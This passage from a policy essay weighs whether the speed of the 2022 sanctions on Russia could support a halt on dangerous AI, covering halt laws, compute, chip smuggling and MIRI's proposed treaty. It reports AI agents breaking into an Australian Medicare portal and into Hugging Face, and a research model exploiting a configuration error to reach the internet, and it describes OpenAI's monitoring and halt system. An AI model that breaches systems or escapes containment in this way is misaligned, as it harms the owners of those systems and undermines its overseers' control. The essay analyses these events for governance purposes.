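Some of these measures continue until someone lifts them, but others, including the American sanctions, lapse unless someone renews them. Under the National Emergencies Act, the emergency behind Executive Order 14024 ends each April unless the president extends it. Trump must have extended it in 2025 and 2026, because the sanctions are still in force.

| Measure | If nobody acts | Who can change the outcome |
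|---|---|---|
| Most EU sanctions on Russia | They end within six months | All 27 governments together can renew them |
| EU reserve freeze since December 2025 | It continues | A qualified majority can end it, if the Commission proposes this |
| US sanctions under Executive Order 14024 | They end within a year | The president can renew them, or end them sooner |
| US licence for Russian diesel | It ends on 7 April 2027 and the sanctions apply again | The Treasury can extend or revoke it |
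| Waiver of the Graham Act | It continues | The president can withdraw it |

The waiver can last because the Graham Act, unlike a 2017 sanctions law, does not require the president to renew waivers every 180 days, according to the law firm Steptoe's note *The Lindsey O. Graham Russia Sanctions Act of 2026*. The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) notes that most of the Act itself expires after five years.

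The risk of a measure lapsing accumulates with each renewal. If each six-monthly renewal has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that the measure is still in force after ten years, or 20 renewals, is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. By contrast, a measure that continues by default stays in place if a vote fails. The number of people who decide also matters. One person can renew the American sanctions or let them lapse, which makes them easy to renew but also fragile.

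Expiry dates do help a coalition act quickly at the start. In February 2022, EU governments could accept the reserve freeze overnight partly because they would vote on it again within months. Some would probably have wanted much more time before agreeing to give up their vetoes permanently.

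## Whether the speed of 2022 would suffice against an AI project that moves

A coalition that can decide overnight and argue about renewals later looks well suited to an emergency, and a dangerous AI project might be one. The hopeful reading of 2022 rests on four claims:

1. Allied governments put parallel bans into force within four days.
2. An AI project depends on a few regulated firms, as Russia's reserves depended on custodians.
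3. The project could not get beyond the allies' reach in less time than they need to act.
4. The conditions that made the allies so quick in 2022 would recur.

If all four claims are true, allies could halt a project before it moved to a country outside the coalition. The claim about 2022 is sound, though limited, and the claims about AI are weaker.

### Four days, with the law already written

The central bank freeze took four days, or five in the United Kingdom, and the SWIFT disconnection took sixteen. In both cases officials could build on existing sanctions law. No coalition government seems to have a similar law on AI training that it could amend over a weekend, so a joint halt would probably take longer than four days.

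Parliaments can sometimes act quickly, though. In March 2022 the British Parliament took two weeks to pass the Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act, which made it easier to add people to the sanctions list. After a bad enough accident, ministers might get a law to halt an AI project passed as quickly. But several parliaments would have to pass such a law at about the same time, and a developer trying to avoid the halt could move to the country whose parliament was slowest.

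### Custodians and cloud providers

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They put the price of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 would cost more than $300 million, so few developers could afford a spare set.

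The table compares the firms that could enforce a halt with the custodians of 2022.

| Firm | What it controls | What it could do on the day of an order | What the target would still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities custodian | The record of the asset | Refuse every instruction | A claim it cannot use |
| Cloud provider | Rented chips and the customer's account | Close the account | Any copy of the weights stored elsewhere |
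| Data-centre operator | The building, its power and its network connection | Cut the power or the connection | Chips it owns, if it can get them out |
| Chip maker | Future deliveries | Stop shipping | Every chip it has already bought |

A cloud provider is the closest equivalent to a custodian, because closing a customer's account stops any training run on the provider's machines, and the customer cannot restart it without finding other machines. A chip maker's refusal to sell would take months to have an effect.

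Banks have spent decades learning to obey sanctions and risk losing their licences if they don't, whereas Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe the infrastructure behind AI training as largely unregulated. They propose identity checks on buyers of compute, a global register of chips, and hardware that can shut down a large cluster remotely or automatically, but they acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready.

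Some developers own the data centres they use, as Google does for training its Gemini models. A government would then have to order the developer itself to stop, with no independent firm to carry out the order as Euroclear did when the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets. Still, if the data centre were in a coalition country, police could enter it and a power company could disconnect it, whereas the allies could not reach the gold Russia held in Moscow.

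Governments could also treat cloud providers like banks without passing any AI law. If the US Treasury put a foreign AI developer on its sanctions list, American cloud companies would have to stop serving it, including from their data centres abroad. This is the best reply to the complaint that compute is unregulated. It seems right for a foreign developer but works less well for a company in the government's own country.

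### Who could give the order today

The American sanctions on Russia rest on a law that lets the president, after declaring an emergency, block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The law is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in Texas. Washington might find the same project easier to sanction if it moved abroad under a foreign owner. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI, declared it a national emergency, but only the president has that power (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

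The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that was still in committee in late November, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so 25 days of fines could equal that minimum revenue. The fines might deter an established company, but the revenue test would exempt a new project with no sales yet.

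Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can also update the amount of training compute at which stricter rules apply without the full approval of the European Parliament. These powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, so they are much harder to use against a developer that trains a model in secret or never sells it there.

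The British government has rejected a proposed power to shut down AI. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would create emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). It gave the problem of movement as its reason, with a spokesperson saying that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (BBC, quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

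The risk that an AI project would move abroad is a reason not to rely on a British halt power alone, but it is a bad argument against having one. Britain's freeze on Russian reserves would also have achieved little alone, and it mattered because other governments imposed their own. If every government waits for the others to have a halt power first, none will have one in an emergency.

The government later took some small steps. On 19 October it tabled an amendment that would help it find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government also sought broad discretion that month to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspectors could help establish that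 a project is dangerous, but inspection alone would not stop it.

Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on companies' cooperation and sets no penalties. The foreign exchange and trade law that Japan used against Russia also covers exports of sensitive technology, so it might help keep chips or model weights in the country, but it was not written to stop a training run.

In 2022 each of these governments could order a bank to block an account, but none of them now seems to have a clear, tested power to make a developer on its own territory stop training immediately.

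### How quickly a project could move

An AI project needs weights, chips and people, which move at very different speeds. The time needed to copy the weights is the easiest to calculate. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and about four and a half hours over one a tenth as fast.

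The other times in the table are rough estimates, since they depend on contracts, spare capacity and border rules.

| Step | Likely time | Possible within four days? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights abroad | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Rent a few dozen chips abroad | Minutes to days | Yes, if a provider has them free |
| Rent thousands of chips abroad | Weeks to months | Only if the developer arranged it beforehand |
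| Ship thousands of chips and install them | Days by air, then weeks to months to install | No |
| Build a data centre for them | Months to years | No |
| Move key staff | A day to fly, often weeks or months for work permits | Some of them |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives an idea of how fast construction can go. It says it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, using an old factory building, and the industry regarded that as extraordinarily quick. A developer on the run would be trying to do the same in a foreign country with allied governments pressing its suppliers to refuse.

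Relocating staff may slow a project down more than the table suggests. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. Some would not want to leave their families or defy their own government, whereas Russia's reserve managers could move assets without having to persuade people to relocate. But researchers can work remotely, at least until someone stops them.

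For training, the claim that a project could not move faster than the allies is mostly right. Even if the allies took sixteen days to act, as they did over SWIFT, a developer starting from nothing could hardly assemble thousands of chips abroad in that time.

But a developer could prepare to move long before anyone ordered a halt. A multinational company may already rent chips in several countries, and it could sign a contract in advance with a data centre outside the coalition. It would then only have to copy its latest weights and resume work. Russia probably did not expect the freeze, but an AI developer could anticipate a halt from that precedent and from the shutdown bills in Congress and the House of Lords.

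Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model above would fit on 25 of them, or about 32 with some spare memory to work in. Those 32 would cost about $1 million at the 2025 price. They could serve only a few users or agents, but that might be enough for some dangerous purposes, such as planning a cyberattack.

### A copy is enough

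If Euroclear blocks a €1 billion deposit, Russia has €1 billion less to spend, because it cannot copy the money. Model weights can be copied, so if a cloud provider blocks one set, any other copies still work as well as before.

Blocking most copies of a model would achieve much less than freezing most of a country's reserves. The allies froze about three quarters of the Russian reserves not held in gold or yuan, and Russia lost the use of that money. If they found and blocked three of four copies of a model, the developer would lose almost nothing, because it could run the fourth and copy it again. Chips are more like reserves. A developer that loses three quarters of its chips has only a quarter of its compute left, and its training run slows down accordingly.

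The allies could also safely announce the freeze on a Saturday, because custodians could still refuse Russia's orders on Monday. An AI developer with the same notice could send its model weights abroad before Monday. It could also have made a spare copy months earlier, when doing so was legal.

A model that can do serious harm can still do that harm after someone else has built a better one. Weights without large amounts of compute do lose their competitive value as rivals release better models. Scher and colleagues thought that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so an old copy would not keep its owner ahead for long.

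### What Australia knew, and when

With an AI system, governments may not learn that anything has happened. In 2022 the allies had three months of shared intelligence before Russia invaded Ukraine, and then everyone could watch the invasion on television. Governments argued about sanctions, but not about whether the invasion had happened.

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

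| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
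| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it. By then 97 days had passed, about as long as the allies' work on SWIFT took from the first planning in November 2021 to a published regulation.

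OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days that passed before the prime minister's office heard of the incident. It found the incident only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and took four more weeks to report it by email. The Australian side then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office, more than twice as long as the allies took to freeze Russia's reserves.

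Those nine days are not a fair test of emergency response, because OpenAI had written that it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and the email went to an inbox meant for the public. A warning that lives were at risk would presumably have reached a minister sooner. OpenAI's part of the delay is more worrying, because no government can respond to an incident that even the developer has not noticed.

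A reporting duty like the one in the American bill would have been a partial remedy at best. The bill exempts incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that these exemptions would exclude the July breach that prompted the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The Medicare agent was also internal, so the bill would probably not have covered that breach either.

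Even when governments know about an incident, they may disagree about what it means. An agent that hacks a statistics portal could be an early sign of a system that nobody can control, or an ordinary security failure that better software would fix. Experts could reach different conclusions from the same logs, and the developer will usually know more about those logs than any ministry. Germany dropped its objection to the SWIFT ban within two days of the invasion in February 2022. It might have objected for much longer if its own experts had doubted that there was a war.

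However, governments have arguably had far more warning about AI than they had about Ukraine. Researchers have been warning publicly for years, and a sufficiently frightening accident could push governments to act, as the pictures from Kyiv did. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but four months later the bill had not left committee. In September some House Democrats wanted to delay Congress's recess until it passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Visible incidents seem to produce proposals within days, but so far they have not been bad enough to produce laws.

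### Thirty-five seconds

Companies can stop their own models much faster than governments can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company tries to contain its models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one part of this effort, a system that tracks the jobs in which research models produce output, such as evaluations and parts of training. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. If the system itself fails, the models also stop, so the restriction holds by default, as the EU's freeze on Russia's reserves has since December 2025.

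The 35 seconds cover only the last step, as do the ten days between the EU's SWIFT regulation and the disconnection. Before that, someone has to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, according to the technology site TechSpot. If staff cannot rule out a breach in another 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. Those two steps add up to about an hour, whereas 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach.

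OpenAI has also stopped work for longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company chose to pause, and it resumed when it thought it had fixed the problem.

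That discretion is the main weakness of a company's halt. Control Room works only on OpenAI's own research infrastructure and only if OpenAI decides to use it. It cannot stop a copy of the weights in someone else's data centre or a developer that wants to continue. The monitoring also takes about 20 per cent as much compute as running the monitored models, according to estimates cited by TechSpot, which gives a less careful competitor a reason to skip it.

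A government could combine the two by requiring every large developer to have such a system and to use it when ordered. The Kill Switch Act would do roughly that. Officials would then only have to decide, and the developer's engineers would carry out the order in seconds. This arrangement would work well when a company has lost control of a model and wants help or political cover to shut it down. If a company defied the order, the government would still need the cloud provider or the police to enforce it.

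### The argument that is left

The argument from speed still holds in a narrower case. If the allies had already passed halt laws and required cloud providers to know their customers, they could probably cut a known developer off from most of the large-scale compute on their territory within days of agreeing that it was dangerous. That would stop a training run that needs thousands of chips, unless the developer had already arranged access to as many outside the coalition.

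The speed of 2022 would not suffice to stop a finished model from being moved. Anyone with access can copy the weights in about half an hour and run them on a few dozen chips, so a four-day response would come too late even if every ally agreed at once. Only the developer's own security and halt systems are fast enough to prevent the copying, and they have to be in place before the emergency.

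## How much leakage an AI halt could tolerate

A halt would miss some chips however quickly the allies acted. The sanctions on Russia were worth having despite such gaps. Traders in third countries replaced about a fifth of the West's lost sales of industrial and dual-use goods, but Russia paid more for those goods and had to find substitutes for others or do without. Each further percentage point that the allies blocked raised Russia's costs. A halt on dangerous AI, by contrast, aims to prevent anyone from training a certain kind of model. It fails if one project outside it gathers enough compute to do so, even if governments stopped every other project.

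### Whether delay is enough

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's total. If the world's stock of chips doubles and monitors still miss 1 per cent of it, a secret project has twice as many chips available.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, thinks that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would kill everyone if developers built it with today's methods. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) therefore compares a halt to a wartime alliance, which has to defeat its enemy and not just deter it. The paper argues that some powerful governments and companies would be so tempted by superintelligence that no threat could deter them.

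Others could reply that delay and higher costs would be useful in a halt too. If a project has to buy smuggled chips at up to twice the normal price and needs a year for a training run instead of a month, other governments have more time to find it. Fewer groups can afford to try, and safety researchers get more time to work. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. They also note that people generally credit the nuclear non-proliferation treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all got the bomb.

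The disagreement is mostly about how bad it would be if a single project evaded the halt. If one superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, a halt that misses some projects only postpones the disaster, unless researchers use the time to make AI safe. If the result would be more like another country acquiring nuclear weapons, a halt that stops most projects is a success.

Unlike leaky sanctions, a leaky halt could also let the least careful project take the lead, because it slows down the developers who obey. MIRI concedes this could happen but thinks a well-designed agreement could prevent it.

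### How long a training run takes

The time a training run takes is the number of operations it requires, divided by the number of chips times the useful operations each chip performs per second. Suppose a run requires 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and a developer has 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

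With 100 chips, the same run takes about 290 days. These inputs are illustrative. The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of an H100's peak in a common number format, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations as this run to train its V3 model.

Better algorithms shorten the time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the example.

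| Years of better algorithms | Operations needed | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 290 days | 5 years |
| One | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10 days | 96 days | 20 months |
| Two | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3 days | 32 days | 7 months |
| Three | 3.7 × 10²² | 1 day | 11 days | 2 months |

A developer with only 16 chips would finish sooner if it delayed the run. Waiting about 18 months for better algorithms would shorten the run from five years to 11 months, so the developer would finish in about two and a half years in total. A halt that limits chips but lets research continue therefore gets weaker every year. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress.

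The same formula shows how much a halt could miss. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts other chips as H100s based on their speed. The next table assumes a single project gets every chip the halt misses.

| Share of the world's chips missed | Number of chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
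|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 145 days |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 2 weeks | 40 years |
| 0.001% | 200 | 145 days | 400 years |

If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations, a halt that misses one chip in a thousand may be good enough for several years, provided research stops too. If it takes 10²⁴, missing even one in ten thousand is too many. Nobody knows the true number, and in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog.

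The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because the missed chips would be spread among many owners. A large training run needs chips with fast connections between them, so the size of the largest hidden cluster matters more than the total number hidden. Large clusters are also the easiest to find. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so 50,000 of them use as much as a town. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips might therefore escape notice, and it could finish the example run in a month.

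### Chips smuggled into China

The closest real evidence comes from American export controls on AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and April 2025.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about a third of the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's. By its central estimates, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025.

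Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, and assumes that these reports cover only about a quarter of the total. After a discount for false or exaggerated allegations, this gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses. For example, Epoch AI based the one-quarter detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

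Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversions, and both are uncertain. American prosecutors have charged people at the server maker Supermicro over the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in a late-2025 audit. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them in other warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the alleged diversions would fall from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

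Newer evidence suggests the opposite. Grunewald also cites a report that one intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, equal to half of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025. Some of those chips may have been Megaspeed's.

Trade statistics suggest large flows too. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Economists used the same kind of comparison to detect goods rerouted to Russia. By contrast, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million. Investigators who need a document for each shipment will evidently find only a small part of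 the trade.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Washington think-tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

The allies would have been pleased if their sanctions on Russia had let through only 3 per cent of the world's supply of some product, but 3 per cent is a lot for an AI halt. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, writes that the more than 450,000 chips smuggled in those two years amount to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. However, the smuggled chips are not all in one place. Chinese sellers told reporters about orders of dozens or a few hundred chips, though some deals ran into the thousands.

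### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries, which was generally legal if the chips' owner was not Chinese. Megaspeed, for instance, installed Nvidia servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up the largest part of the compute available to Chinese companies.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
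|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That reason seems weak, because chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's compute.

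On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips by companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to such companies. Data centres that already do this must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

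The rule came 49 months after the first chip controls. The EU also took 49 months to restrict exports to Kyrgyzstan. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

It still allows a project of the size in the example. The licence requirement starts at 12 million in total processing performance, a measure used in export rules. An H100 counts for 15,840, so a data centre can provide Chinese companies with about 760 of them without a licence. At the speed in the example, 760 chips would complete 10²⁴ operations in 38 days. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting the chips between connected sites.

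The same rule formally removed an export control on certain model weights. The US government had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce this control. Removing it may matter little for competition with China, but a halt would need such a control because weights are easier to move than chips.

A Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips abroad may still be able to rent them in China. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents according to which Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

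### The agreement MIRI proposes

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement meant to stop training, not just slow it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how many operations anyone may use to train a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | A week to two years |
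| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

The times in the last column are shorter than in the earlier example because Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and less waiting. The agreement would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Developers have published the weights of many existing models, so governments could not stop people from running them. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt in place before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

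Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and put it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. In that time, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish four runs like the one in the example. The authors suggest that governments could instead declare the largest data centres within ten days and the next largest within another 30, though this would give smaller operators more time to hide their chips.

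The coalition would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and could limit how many the world makes each year. It would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because more efficient training would make the thresholds meaningless. By the trend cited when the thresholds were published in November 2025, a developer now needs only about a third as many operations as it did then to get the same result.

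If one member suspected another of hiding a project, it could request an inspection, which could happen within 24 hours. If a member or non-member appeared to be heading for superintelligence, the coalition would start with sanctions, then escalate to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling its chips. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy the chips. The sanctions on Russia did not include anything comparable to these last steps.

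### Whether it could work without every country

MIRI argues in a post that a coalition can succeed even if some countries stay out, as long as it controls chips, factories and cloud access. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory these chips need. Scher estimates that only about three factories in the world make the processors. Inspectors could watch those factories much more easily than customs officers could watch every border around Russia.

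A country outside the coalition could not buy new chips or rent the coalition's, and its existing chips would gradually wear out. MIRI's proposal would also forbid citizens of member countries from helping with banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it could face arrest. Countries that joined would get help with the costs and access to monitored compute for approved uses, while those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. Taiwan might not be able to sign, but it could accept inspections anyway, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

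The argument is strong for a country with few chips and no factories to make them. Such a country might still attract researchers or let a member's companies hide a project there, but it could not easily assemble a large cluster. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to make up for it. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about an agreement that covers only the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, and expect the next closest country to catch up in a couple of years.

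MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, so an AI halt that worked no better than those sanctions would fail by MIRI's own standard.

Existing chips are a bigger problem, because controlling the factories doesn't affect chips that buyers already have. Waiting for them to wear out would help only if research also stopped. Suppose that half of a country's chips fail within five years while the efficiency of algorithms keeps tripling every year. The remaining chips could then do as much as about 120 times the original stock could with today's algorithms. MIRI's case therefore depends on the research ban, and Scher calls verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points.

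China is the greatest difficulty. MIRI assumes that China would be a member, but China did not join the 2022 sanctions. The sanctions coalition did include the countries that matter most for making advanced chips, as the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan all restricted exports to Russia. But by ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, half of them Chinese-made. One per cent of that total, working together at the speed in the example, could complete 10²⁴ operations in 38 hours.

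Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute, and its chips may not perform as well as promised. But even if all the Chinese-made chips were half as fast as promised, they would still be equivalent to about 450,000 H100s, and Chinese factories can make more. MIRI says China has been slow to replace foreign suppliers. That limits how quickly its stock can grow, but China can still use the chips it has.

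If China joined, much of this problem would be easier to solve. Its government could order Huawei to stop making AI chips or to let inspectors track them. It could also find smuggled chips more easily than American investigators can, because selling them isn't illegal in China and their owners have had less reason to hide them from the Chinese authorities. Without China, the allies could still try to cut Chinese companies off from the chips they rent abroad, which provide about 36 per cent of their compute. That would slow those companies, but they could still train models at home.
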